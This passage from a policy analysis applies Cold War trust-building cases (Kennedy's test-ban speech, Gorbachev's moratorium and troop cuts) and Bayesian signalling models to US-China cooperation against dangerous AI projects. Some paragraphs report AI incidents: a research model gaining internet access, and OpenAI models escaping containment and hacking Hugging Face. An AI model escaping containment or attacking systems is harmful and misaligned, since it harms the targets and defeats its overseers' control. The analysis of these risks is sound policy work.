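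It is hard to know how much the speech caused. A Hoover Institution history of the US arms control agency records that Kennedy had decided by April 1961 to seek a complete test ban, which had been one of President Eisenhower's goals since 1958. The missile crisis had presumably also given both leaders a reason to want calmer relations before the speech. It is also unclear whether anyone was following Osgood. Bunn says that Kennedy knew the book, but McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later said that he had only recently heard of GRIT and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech.

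The steps also required little sacrifice. The treaty left underground testing legal, and Clinton St. Quarterly, though sympathetic to GRIT, concedes that neither side made a concession that closed off future options. The New York Review of Books (1970) was harsher, calling the treaty the outstanding example of disarmament talks as a "theater of delusion". The Soviet Union could have stopped testing in the atmosphere and continued underground even if it intended to exploit the thaw, so its restraint was weak evidence of its intentions. The case is better evidence that one government's step can speed up an agreement that both already want.

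### Which of Gorbachev's moves convinced the West

Gorbachev made a much longer series of moves, and American officials had much stronger reasons to doubt him. On 28 July 1985, four months after taking office, he declared that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests from 6 August until the new year, and for longer if the United States stopped too. According to Bidgood and Revill, he renewed the moratorium in January, May and August 1986 and in January 1987. He kept to it for about 19 months, while the United States conducted more than 20 tests. He ended it only after an American test in February 1987.

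Washington dismissed Gorbachev's moratorium on nuclear testing as propaganda. Khrushchev had begun a similar moratorium in 1958 and abruptly resumed testing three years later, and officials who remembered this were determined not to be fooled again. Some of them believed that the Soviets had rushed through unusually many tests just before the new moratorium began. Reagan told reporters that they had "finished their tests; they don't have any more to do". The United States was modernising its nuclear forces while the Soviet programme had slowed, so a joint halt would have hindered the United States more. Some officials also suspected that Gorbachev wanted to hold back Reagan's planned missile defences, and a Soviet document from 1986 suggests they may have been partly right.

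Gorbachev's announcement made matters worse. He wrote to Reagan privately but went public the next day, which Jack Matlock, later the US ambassador in Moscow, called "typical Soviet procedure when no agreement is expected". Following Osgood's rule of announcing steps publicly therefore backfired. Bidgood and Revill advise governments to discuss a step privately with their rival first.

At the start, then, the moratorium might have been about as easy for an insincere Soviet leader as for a sincere one. It became a greater sacrifice with each American test that the Soviet Union did not answer with its own. Alan Collins (1998), in *GRIT, Gorbachev and the end of the Cold War*, credits this persistence with beginning to break down Western suspicion. Goldstein and Freeman found that it impressed the American public and US allies but only a few officials in the Reagan administration. It also helped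 revive talks on testing, which led to a joint verification experiment in 1988 and the ratification of two long-delayed testing treaties in 1990.

In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000, a promise that required him to give up almost nothing at the time. The American negotiator Maynard Glitman, interviewed for ADST's oral history *The INF Treaty, Part II* (2016), considered the speech some of the best work the Soviets did in that era. He also remembered Gorbachev more than once making an offer that would have moved the talks forward but was later withdrawn.

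The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987, was much more substantial. It abolished all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By the end of its three-year elimination period the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them, according to Brookings (2016), and about two thirds were Soviet. Moscow also let American inspectors onto its missile sites. Wheeler, Baker and Considine (2016), in *Trust or verification*, argue that accepting verification was itself an act of trust, because it meant accepting vulnerability. A government planning to cheat would also have had good reason to refuse inspection. At the Moscow summit in May 1988, Reagan dropped his anti-communist rhetoric. The timing suggests that the treaty had changed his mind, although he had also met Gorbachev several times by then.

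On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops within two years and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, and he asked for nothing in exchange. NATO had long feared that those tanks would lead a surprise attack. Giving them up would have hurt a Soviet leader who was planning such an attack far more than one who only wanted security. Of all these moves, the troop cuts come closest to Kydd's idea of a reassuring signal. Even so, Bidgood and Revill note that relations were not certain to keep improving under George H. W. Bush, who took office six weeks later.

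By 1991 the two sides were responding to each other far more quickly. On 27 September Bush announced that the United States would withdraw or destroy most of its short-range nuclear weapons whether or not Moscow did the same, and Gorbachev answered with similar cuts eight days later. Many senior Soviet officials still doubted that the American offer was genuine and had to be persuaded. Circumstances as well as trust had changed since 1985. A failed coup that August had raised fears about who controlled the Soviet arsenal, and Moscow badly needed the savings.

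### Whether Soviet weakness explains it better

*Gorbachev and GRIT*, a paper from the American research organisation RAND, examines whether arms control succeeded because of unilateral actions or in spite of them. One rival explanation is that the Soviet Union was losing the competition and had to give way. According to Kieninger, George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, believed that the path to the INF Treaty had to begin with an American build-up because Moscow would not otherwise have given up its own missiles.

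Schneider and colleagues tested the competing explanations on monthly data from 1948 to 1989. They scored each month by how cooperative or hostile Soviet actions towards the United States were, and looked for changes that the previous pattern could not explain. Soviet behaviour abruptly became more cooperative when Gorbachev took power and stayed that way, but there was no significant further effect in the months when he announced unilateral steps. The two countries still responded to each other tit for tat, but at a friendlier level. Soviet behaviour tracked American behaviour more closely under Reagan than under earlier presidents, though the researchers could not tell whether his toughness had caused Soviet moderation.

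These results weaken the claim that GRIT transformed relations, but they measure Moscow's actions rather than Washington's beliefs. A signal can change the receiver's beliefs without changing how the sender later behaves. The researchers also acknowledge that their scoring system may give too little weight to tacit bargaining.

Forsberg (1999), in *Power, interests and trust*, offers the best evidence that weakness doesn't fully explain Soviet concessions. The Soviet Union was equally weak when it dealt with West Germany and with Japan, two countries of roughly similar power. It accepted a united Germany inside NATO, which had seemed unthinkable, but refused to give Japan the disputed Kurile Islands, even though they mattered less to Moscow. Forsberg attributes the difference to trust, which had grown between Moscow and Bonn but not between Moscow and Tokyo. The comparison is imperfect because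 East Germany was collapsing, so Moscow could not have blocked unification without serious consequences, whereas it could keep the islands by doing nothing.

A weak state can also be sincere. Nogee judged in *Gorbachev's Arms Control Strategy*, written while Gorbachev was in power, that Gorbachev was ready to make genuine concessions because his domestic reforms depended on an arms agreement. Weakness may therefore explain why Gorbachev wanted to cut his forces, but not why the West believed him, since a weak but hostile Soviet Union might also have made concessions to gain time to recover. Destroyed missiles and disbanded divisions were more reassuring than the moratorium partly because a recovered Soviet Union could not have restored them quickly.

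Some scholars think the debate is too narrow. *Security dilemmas and the end of the Cold War* (1999), a reply to Collins, accepts that GRIT helped end the military conflict but denies that the Cold War was only about the military balance. Lebow (1999), in *The rise and fall of the Cold War in comparative perspective*, objects to the near-exclusive focus on Gorbachev, arguing that the conflict had been changing long before he came to power.

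Whether Gorbachev's concessions depended on Soviet weakness matters a good deal for AI. He could save money by giving up weapons his country could hardly afford. Neither Washington nor Beijing is in that position today, and a government that shuts down a promising AI project gives up something it expects to become more valuable. The two governments may therefore be less willing than he was to make large concessions without getting something in return.

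### How far repeated signals can raise trust

How much a rival learns from a series of steps depends on how much more likely a sincere government is to take each one than an insincere one. Suppose Washington puts the chance that Beijing is sincere at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Beijing then takes a step that a sincere government is 5.7 times as likely to take as an insincere one, roughly the ratio for the riskiest moves in Yoder and Haynes's experiment. The odds become 5.7 to 4, and Washington's estimate rises to about 59%. A second, independent step of the same strength raises the odds to 32.5 to 4, or about 89%.

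Suppose instead that a sincere government is only 1.5 times as likely as an insincere one to perform each act, about the ratio for the safest moves in the experiment. After one such act, trust rises from 20% to 27%. Beijing would need four to get past 50% and nine to reach the 89% that two strong signals achieved.

Real signals are rarely independent, because a government that has decided to deceive its rival will usually keep doing so. Suppose a sincere Beijing would always take both of the stronger steps, and an insincere Beijing would take the first only 17.5% of the time, which gives the same ratio of 5.7. If an insincere Beijing that had faked the first step were 60% likely to fake the second, seeing the second step would raise trust from 59% to only about 70%. If it were certain to fake the second, seeing that step would not raise trust at all.

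Signals can also be linked by a shared cause or source. Two arrests may both result from one anti-corruption campaign, or Washington may know about both only from the same informant. Osgood's advice to vary the steps helps with this. For example, a single handover of Beijing's own evidence might rule out a collector even if a dozen prosecutions would not.

### A ladder for AI enforcement

The two governments could arrange their steps so that each step exposes a different kind of insincere partner. Nobody has tried this, and the sequence below is only one possible order.

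| Step | What both governments would do | Insincere partner most likely to balk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agree on a list of forbidden kinds of project | None, though a shielder may argue for narrow wording |
| 2 | Each hand over evidence about one suspect project | Collector |
| 3 | Stop a project that no government supports, and split the cost | Free-rider |
| 4 | Each act against a minor client of its own | Shielder, selective enforcer |
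| 5 | Each act against a client that it values | Shielder, selective enforcer |

The list reveals almost nothing about either side, but the later steps depend on it. The hardest problem is the gap between the last two steps. Under Kydd's formula, once trust passes 50%, an act distinguishes a sincere government from a shielder only if it matters more than whatever comes next. When the steps grow in importance, each one matters less than the next. A shielder at this stage might therefore sacrifice a minor client to protect an important one, just as insincere players in the laboratory cooperated early to cheat later. The governments could reduce that temptation by making the final cases similar in size, so that no single one is worth a long deception, or by backing the last step with a deposit.

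A failed raid alone should not end the sequence. If each of the last three steps had a 60% chance of success between sincere partners, all three would succeed only about 22% of the time, so a rule that stopped at any failure would usually stop two honest governments. But failures cannot be ignored, because at the failure rates assumed earlier, a single one would lower trust from 59% to about 39%. A sensible response would be to repeat the same step with another case.

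Some conduct should stop the sequence immediately. If Beijing warned the company before a raid, or used American intelligence to buy more chips, Washington would have good reason to stop sharing intelligence. It should also stop if Beijing missed an agreed deadline for something within its control, such as recalling the engineers, and would not explain why. Beijing would have the same grounds to stop if Washington tipped off the host state or proposed action only against Chinese companies. Following Osgood, a government that stopped could keep the steps it had already taken and refuse to take bigger ones until its partner caught up.

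### Whether there is time to climb it

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a different agreement, a pause in frontier AI development between a leading country and a follower, but its reasoning is relevant to any slow process. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer the pause has lasted, the faster a country that secretly resumed development would catch up. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months to catch the leader at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months after two years. As the time to respond shrinks, the countries need more monitoring, and after 18.9 months it costs more than the agreement is worth to them. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes cooperation impossible from the start.

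Gan intends these numbers as illustrations, and the model does not include trust. Joint enforcement probably faces its own time pressure, though, because growing computing power would give more third parties the resources for a dangerous project and let them finish it sooner.

The Cold War cases give some idea of how long this could take. Kennedy's speech led to a treaty in about six weeks, but the preparation had already been done. Gorbachev needed 28 months to get from the test moratorium to the INF Treaty and 40 months to reach the troop cuts. Both periods are longer than Gan's 18.9 months and the roughly 25 months Trump has left in office. If each of the five steps above took four months, the governments would finish in 20 months. At two months each they would finish in ten, but each government would have little time to check what the other had done before taking the next step.

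The two governments could save time by taking the first three steps at the same time, since those put little at risk. The last two are harder to rush because much of their value as evidence comes from watching what a government does after it has had a chance to cheat.

The port project will finish training in four months, so the two governments could not take the earlier steps before deciding what to do about it. They would have to consider the last step with trust at perhaps 20%. They might still act if neither had to go first. For example, the engineers could leave on the same day that the host state cut the power, and each side could put down a deposit that it would forfeit if it held back.

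## Restraint and enforcement at home

A government that doesn't trust its rival enough to act with it abroad can still act at home. In 2026, political scientists in the *American Political Science Review* extended Kydd's model to domestic choices, arguing that how a government treats its own citizens and companies can begin to build trust when any deal with the rival looks too dangerous. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus had already argued in *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation* (2023) that the same dispositions shape how leaders weigh costs at home and in an international crisis.

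### Why a step at home can be safer

In Kydd's game, a sincere player hesitates to cooperate because its partner may cheat. This fear matters less when a government reforms its welfare system, since nearly all the benefits and burdens fall on that government whatever foreign governments do. The 2026 article calls this *payoff independence* and measures it from 0 to 1 with β. β is close to 0 for cutting an army, because the result depends heavily on whether the rival cuts its army too, and close to 1 for welfare reform. Allowing a free press falls in between, since a foreign government could use it to spread propaganda.

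In the article's numerical example, mutual cooperation is worth 1 to either type of government and mutual defection is worth 0. A government that cooperates while the other defects gets −0.9. Defecting while the other cooperates is worth −0.1 to a sincere government and 1.5 to an insincere one. The table applies these numbers to the worst case, in which the rival is certain to defect in the first round.

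| | Cooperates, β = 0 | Defects, β = 0 | Cooperates, β = 0.6 | Defects, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere government | −0.90 | 0 | 0.24 | −0.06 |
| Insincere government | −0.90 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.90 |

When β is 0, sincere and insincere governments have identical payoffs, so both defect and a rival can't tell them apart by their behaviour. When β is 0.6, a sincere government prefers to cooperate even though its rival will cheat, because it wants the reform for its own sake. An insincere government's payoff would be 0.66 lower if it cooperated than if it defected.

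The change comes at β = 0.45, where a sincere government facing a rival that is certain to cheat gets the same payoff from cooperating, β − 0.9(1 − β), as from defecting, −0.1β. Above that value, a sincere government will take the step however little it trusts its rival and however important the step is. If β were 0 and the other numbers stayed the same, it would need at least 30% trust to take a first step as important as the later decision. Independence therefore removes the Goldilocks problem when trust is low. It does not help much when trust is already high, because an insincere government then has good reason to fake sincerity.

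Observers must also be able to infer something about foreign policy from the domestic step, which they could not do from a new speed limit. A government's preferences at home and abroad need only be moderately correlated, according to the article, but which domestic acts are informative depends on what worries the rival.

### Freed dissidents and jailed communists

The article's main case is the Soviet Union under Gorbachev. In 1986 he released the physicist Andrei Sakharov, the country's best-known dissident, from internal exile. Exit visas for Soviet Jews rose from 1,000 in 1986 to 80,000 in 1988, and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, invited Shultz to submit names of people who might want to leave. Under *glasnost*, a policy of openness, Soviet leaders allowed cinemas to show *Repentance*, a film critical of Stalin. Gorbachev expected openness to reduce corruption and make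 the economy more efficient, benefits that depended little on the West.

Shultz later wrote that Sakharov's release had impressed some of Gorbachev's harshest sceptics. A senior CIA analyst recalled that until the second half of 1988, people could still argue that the Soviet Union would drift back to its old ways. They could no longer dismiss the reforms as mere talk after a party conference that summer approved local elections and more independent courts, and Gorbachev removed several conservatives in September.

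Kydd regards the INF Treaty of December 1987 as the first important costly signal of the period. Sakharov had returned from exile a year earlier, so the domestic reforms may have helped make the treaty possible. Their effect is hard to isolate, though, because Gorbachev was also keeping up his nuclear test moratorium in 1986, and much of the testimony comes from memoirs and interviews given after the outcome was known. The political scientists also chose a case in which trust had grown, and judged for themselves how independent each reform was.

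The paper's second case is an illiberal government in South Korea. Park Chung-hee took part in a military coup there in May 1961. He had past communist ties, and American intelligence could not rule out that he was a communist agent. The United States withheld recognition and aid. Park cracked down on communists anyway and began an authoritarian programme of modernisation. By October the American ambassador reported that the regime offered "much hope", and President Kennedy received Park at the White House before the end of the year.

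This is an example of what the article calls *asymmetric* trust-building, in which one government moves first knowing that the other will not respond yet. Park could move first because he wanted the crackdown anyway and was fairly confident that Washington would back an anti-communist. But he was a client seeking a patron, and neither Xi nor Trump is in that position. The more useful lesson is that Park reassured Washington by acting on what it feared. A Chinese law that made chatbots more polite would please some AI safety researchers, but it would not show Washington that Beijing would close the port project.

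### Restraint compared with enforcement

A government can restrain its own AI development, for example by pausing the training of its most powerful models. It can also enforce rules against people and companies under its control, for example by prosecuting chip smugglers or stopping a domestic company from supplying a forbidden project. The two differ greatly in how much they depend on the rival.

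A pause is a risky gesture in the same way as an arms cut. In *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) warns that a state that slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals. If Washington paused for six months and Beijing did not, the United States would lose six months of its lead, so Washington would probably refuse if it had little trust in Beijing, even if it were sincere.

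If Beijing prosecuted a Chinese company for supplying the port project, Beijing's losses would depend less on what Washington did. It would lose some business and the promised copy of the model in any case. Washington's actions would still matter somewhat, because an American company might take over the contract, and the project would then continue with Beijing's rival in charge.

Enforcement at home is also better evidence than restraint of a government's willingness to police others. The test for each move is which insincere partners would refuse to copy it.

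| Act at home | How far the result depends on the rival | Insincere partner most likely to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the country's own frontier training | Heavily | Free-rider |
| Prosecute smugglers who supply the rival | Little | None |
| Prosecute a national company for supplying a forbidden project | Partly | Shielder, selective enforcer |
| Require licences for all large projects, including those of its own companies | Partly | Shielder, selective enforcer, if it really applies the law |

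A domestic pause in AI training is good evidence that a government fears AI, and fear is one reason it might want joint enforcement to work. But a pause is weak evidence that the government would hurt a friend, because a government shielding a client could pause training at home and let the client continue abroad.

The second row applies mainly to Washington. American prosecutors who jail people for smuggling chips into China are protecting an American advantage, so even a government that enforces selectively would do it gladly. Beijing would send a much more informative signal by jailing the same smugglers, because China would be giving up chips it wants.

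### What American companies and states have done

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Three days into the pause, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council that the company had slowed its development before and would do so again (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026).

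OpenAI lost about 11 days of work on its best models because of the pause. Altman's remark was plainly meant for foreign governments, among others, but a simpler explanation for the pause is that the company had lost control of something and needed to fix it. OpenAI is also the wrong sender for this signal, because a Chinese official learns from the episode how the company responds to losing control, but almost nothing about whether the US government would order a company to stop.

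The episode is more useful as evidence of what is possible. If a leading company can halt its largest training runs within days, a government that failed to stop a training run at home would find it harder to claim that it was unable to. If observers expected a sincere government to fail only 20% of the time, instead of the 40% assumed earlier, a failure would lower trust from 50% to about 18%, rather than 31%. This applies only partly to the port project, because its operator does not want to stop.

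State laws are a poor signal for a similar reason. California already requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, and New York will do so from January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first fine would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. State legislators wrote these laws for their own voters, and the federal government has been hostile to them. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. At most, Beijing may conclude that the American politicians who want AI rules do not conduct foreign policy.

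On the morning of his September summit with Xi, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI policy where it was because "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department. Taken literally, this is a promise to prosecute, so the department's record against American companies is the obvious evidence for Beijing to examine.

### American chip-smuggling cases

The most relevant case so far is that of Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company that bought large numbers of chips from Nvidia, the leading American AI chipmaker. ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports that the Commerce and Justice Departments began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, as part of a wider inquiry into foreign companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The port project would need similar work, tracing chips through shell companies and establishing who knew.

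At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, apologised for falling short of company standards and said he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls, and a Justice Department official said it had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company.

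The hearing embarrassed one of America's most valuable companies, a small harm compared with a prosecution or a loss of sales. The senators were addressing American voters and the Commerce Department. They also had reasons for holding the hearing that were unrelated to dangerous AI projects, including a scandal over Huang's personal conduct that had led him to resign briefly in November. Above all, they were angry that chips were reaching China. Washington would have held this hearing whether it was sincere or wanted to use an AI agreement against Chinese companies.

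Beijing may learn more from the years in which there was little enforcement. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters story, refers to reporting that the Commerce Department ignored the smuggling of Nvidia chips. Any such leniency benefited China. But if Washington was lenient with its most important chip company when China was the customer, Beijing could reasonably expect the same if the customer were a dangerous start-up in a friendly country.

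Prosecuting chip smugglers is useful regardless of what it reveals about intentions. Barnett points out that smuggled chips may leave no formal records, so governments that later wanted to restrain AI would struggle to find the chips. When American prosecutors break up a smuggling network, later third-party AI projects can't use it.

### Chinese rules and open-weight models

China regulated generative AI at the national level before the United States did. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require companies whose public chatbots could sway opinion to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Chinese companies have had to spend time and money complying, and some delayed products. The rules also require output to reflect "core socialist values", which suggests that Beijing was thinking more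 about its own public than about Washington.

The measures exempt systems that developers do not offer to the public in mainland China. A model trained in a foreign port and given privately to a Chinese company would therefore be exempt. The measures are some evidence that Beijing will burden its AI industry to keep political control, but the port project does not threaten that control until somebody uses the model.

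Beijing can order an AI company to bring its engineers home, since it has already done far more harm than that to its technology companies. In April 2021 regulators fined the e-commerce group Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for abusing its market power. As with OpenAI's pause, the fine is stronger evidence of ability than of willingness, and it should make Washington less ready to accept the excuse that the company ignored a genuine order.

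Open-weight models would be a harder test, because Beijing gains influence from them. Roytburg reports that China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries in July 2026 and presented it to the developing world as a way of sharing AI. If Beijing stopped a Chinese developer from publishing the weights of a strong but dangerous model, it would give up some of that influence. A shielder that saw the developer as a client would be reluctant to do so.

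The gesture would also become more valuable over time. Barnett rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can find and delete every copy, but Beijing could stop withholding a model on any day. It would have to keep choosing restraint while foreign users and its own companies asked for the weights. This would give Washington new evidence each month, much as a joint office would if both governments had to keep funding it.

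China could have innocent reasons for refusing to restrict open models. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, told the Security Council that his team had used a Chinese open model to fight off an attack in the summer of 2026 because the safeguards on closed American models had blocked them. A Chinese refusal to restrict open models in general would therefore be weak evidence of bad faith, much weaker than a refusal to hold back a specific model that both governments had tested and found dangerous.

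### The chip rule that came into force during the summit

Washington tightened its chip controls just before the Shenzhen summit, closer to it than most reports suggested. The new rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The rule requires a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world if the exporter knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 model. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia,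 Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, although buyers headquartered in the United States can qualify for an exemption.

Parts of this would help against the port project. Smugglers would find it harder to collect 30,000 chips in Southeast Asia, and the site would be about 40 times over the threshold if it served a Chinese company. The rule also shows that Washington will inconvenience friendly host countries, which it would have to do in the port case.

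The data centre limit depends on where the customer has its headquarters, not on what it is building. A start-up from a country without an embargo could train a model to attack power grids without reaching the limit, while a Chinese company could not train even a harmless translation system without reaching it. The rule also exempts qualifying American buyers in five countries, which is close to the opposite of the equal treatment that CCTV's post demanded and is consistent with selective enforcement.

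Chinese officials objected at once. A foreign ministry spokesman called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Deccan Chronicle, *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit*, 2026). The commerce ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). These statements are weak evidence of how alarmed Beijing was. In June, the commerce ministry had also accused Washington of abusing export controls (Global Times, *China urges US to correct erroneous practices*, 2026) over guidance that lawyers regarded as more a clarification than a new curb (Liu, *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, 2026).

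Chinese officials could read the rule in several ways, including as proof that Washington wants to hold China back and would use an AI agreement to do so. The chairman of the House committee on China gave them grounds for this reading when he said in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026) that the rule "sends a message to the CCP" and called China America's "foremost enemy".

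Beijing might instead take the rule as a bargaining move. Reuters noted that Trump often threatens or punishes Beijing over technology before such meetings, and looser chip controls had been one of Xi's main requests in September. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, so Washington could still soften it. Or Beijing might see the rule as mainly American politics, since Reuters thought the Commerce Department was scrambling to look tough after the smuggling reports.

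Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, thinks officials in Beijing blame divisions inside the administration, which gives them a reason to stay close to Trump. Her view, reported in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), fits Xi's warm welcome. It is harder to reconcile with *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Treasury Secretary Bessent had proposed the channel for AI incidents two months earlier. The officials offering cooperation on AI were thus the same ones restricting China's chips, so Beijing can't easily treat the rule as the work of a faction that has no say in the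 talks.

None of this proves that Washington would exploit joint enforcement. A government that sincerely wanted to stop dangerous third parties, but also wanted to stay ahead of China, would probably have issued a similar rule. The rule should therefore change a careful Chinese analyst's view of Washington only slightly, though less careful analysts may react as Mao did in 1950.

Frequent reversals in U.S. export controls weaken the evidence further. In November 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for one year a rule that extended export restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies. In January 2026 its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review. Ten months later the bureau tightened controls again. Beijing has little reason to take either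 the earlier concessions or the latest rule as evidence of lasting U.S. intentions, whether friendly or hostile.

Washington could use the same system to reassure Beijing by changing whom it applies to. It might require a licence for any project above the threshold that trains a model with certain dangerous abilities, whoever owns the project, and apply the rule to American companies abroad as well. If Washington only wanted to hold back Chinese companies, it would be reluctant to accept such a rule, because American companies would be the largest group affected.

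### Acts that governments take for their own reasons

Nearly every act described here has a domestic explanation. OpenAI was responding to a containment failure, senators were responding to a scandal, and Chinese regulators wanted to control speech. A sceptic could say that the governments and companies would have done all of it without considering a rival, so the rival learns nothing from it.

Domestic acts can reassure a rival even when they are taken for domestic reasons. Gorbachev wanted a more efficient economy and Park wanted to crush his opponents, and their acts were persuasive partly because neither man was trying to impress Washington. In the 2026 model, an act taken for its own sake reveals preferences better than one designed to impress. A rival should be more suspicious of a prosecution that the other side announces at a summit than of one that local newspapers have been covering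 for a year.

The motive behind an act of enforcement at home matters because it may not carry over to policing abroad. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 20% chance that Washington is sincere about policing third-party AI projects, and the United States then jails someone for smuggling chips to China. A sincere Washington might do this 80% of the time, but an insincere one might do it 90% of the time, since many insincere governments would be glad to hurt Chinese companies. Beijing should then lower its estimate slightly, to about 18%.

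Suppose the prosecutors charge an American cloud company with renting computing power to a forbidden project that has no link to China, in a country friendly to the United States. They might bring such a case 30% of the time if Washington is sincere and 10% of the time if it isn't. Beijing's estimate of the probability that Washington is sincere should then rise from 20% to about 43%, even though the prosecutors never thought about Beijing.

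Chinese analysts could look for cases where the usual domestic motives would have discouraged enforcement. If Washington pursued the cloud company after the scandal had left the news, and against the wishes of a large donor or a friendly host government, those motives would explain the decision poorly. Americans could apply the same test to a Chinese prosecution, and check whether the accused company had lost the party's favour before anyone mentioned AI.

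Trust of 43% is still too low for a sincere government to rely on its rival in Kydd's final round, but it would make the next step much easier to choose. If trust on both sides rose from 20% to 43%, the range of stakes that separates sincere governments from insincere ones would widen from 0.40–0.67 to 0.86–6. Two governments that cannot choose the size of their cases would then be far more likely to find one in that range.

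## Transparency: incident reports, disclosures and shared evidence

A prosecution at home can reassure a rival only if the rival learns of it and understands what it was for. Disclosure can provide that information, and it can also be a costly signal, because a government with something to hide has more to lose by opening its records. Washington and Beijing could report AI incidents to each other, disclose where their data centres are and what their models can do, open their enforcement files, or hand over intelligence about a third party. An insincere government could agree to an incident channel and lose almost nothing, so a stronger signal would be to hand over evidence against its own client, which would expose a project it wanted to protect.

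### The incident channel

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent proposed an AI incident alert channel to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026, and that the proposal left out chip export controls. Sedensky (2026) describes the channel in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* as a way to flag incidents that threaten national security.

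Officials have since been vague about what the channel will cover. Brown's *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (2026) reports that Bessent told Axios his talks with Beijing had dealt with uncontrolled AI agents and with non-state groups using AI for cyber or biological threats. In a speech on 10 November he spoke only of alerts about "serious incidents", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* notes that Bessent gave no start date and did not explain how officials would handle an alert. It also narrows the channel's scope to incidents involving each country's own models. If that is right, the channel might not cover the port project even after an attack, because the project's model may belong to neither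 country.

The two governments may not have settled how the channel will work. Brown's article appeared on 3 October, a week after both governments had announced the channel, but in it Bessent still said he planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would agree. He may have recorded the interview earlier. No reports of either government using the channel had emerged by 5 December, though a private alert might not become public.

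Agreeing to such a channel does little to prove a government's intentions, because it can leave the phone unanswered and decide case by case what counts as serious. China's one-page statement after the September summit gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The Center for American Progress, which had called for an "AI red phone" before the summit, concedes that the two countries have a mixed record of using such lines. In February 2023, just after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

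Suppose Washington thinks there is a 20% chance that Beijing is sincere. A sincere Beijing would agree to the channel 95% of the time and an insincere one 90% of the time. If Beijing agrees, Washington's estimate that it is sincere should rise to 21%.

### Reporting one's own failures

A government hurts its own interests when it reports an embarrassing incident of its own. After OpenAI's models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, the Center for American Progress proposed that American officials open the September talks with a technical briefing on the attack and take questions from the Chinese. The briefing would have helped Beijing argue that American companies are the main danger, and details of the escape might have helped someone attack an American laboratory.

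However, OpenAI had already disclosed the attack in July, so repeating its public account would have revealed little about Washington. A Chinese official would have learned more from information that was still secret, such as what the US government had known beforehand and what it then required of OpenAI. In September, the Center for American Progress could not tell whether federal authorities were investigating the company, so an honest answer on these points might have been uncomfortable for Washington.

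Admitting that a model broke out of a well-guarded system can also be a boast, because only a very capable model could do it. Beijing would reasonably give more weight to a report of plain negligence.

Bessent said that Kimi, a Chinese AI model, had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, an American AI company. Beijing would have revealed little by reporting this to Washington, which evidently already knew. Such reports are still useful as a check on honesty, because a government that doesn't know which of its failures its rival has discovered risks being caught whenever it hides one.

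Suppose a sincere Beijing would report a serious and secret failure half the time, while an insincere one would do so 10% of the time. A single report would then raise Washington's confidence that Beijing is sincere from 20% to about 56%. Silence is weaker evidence, because there may have been nothing to report. If such a failure happens in half of all six-month periods, six months of silence should lower that confidence only from 20% to about 16%.

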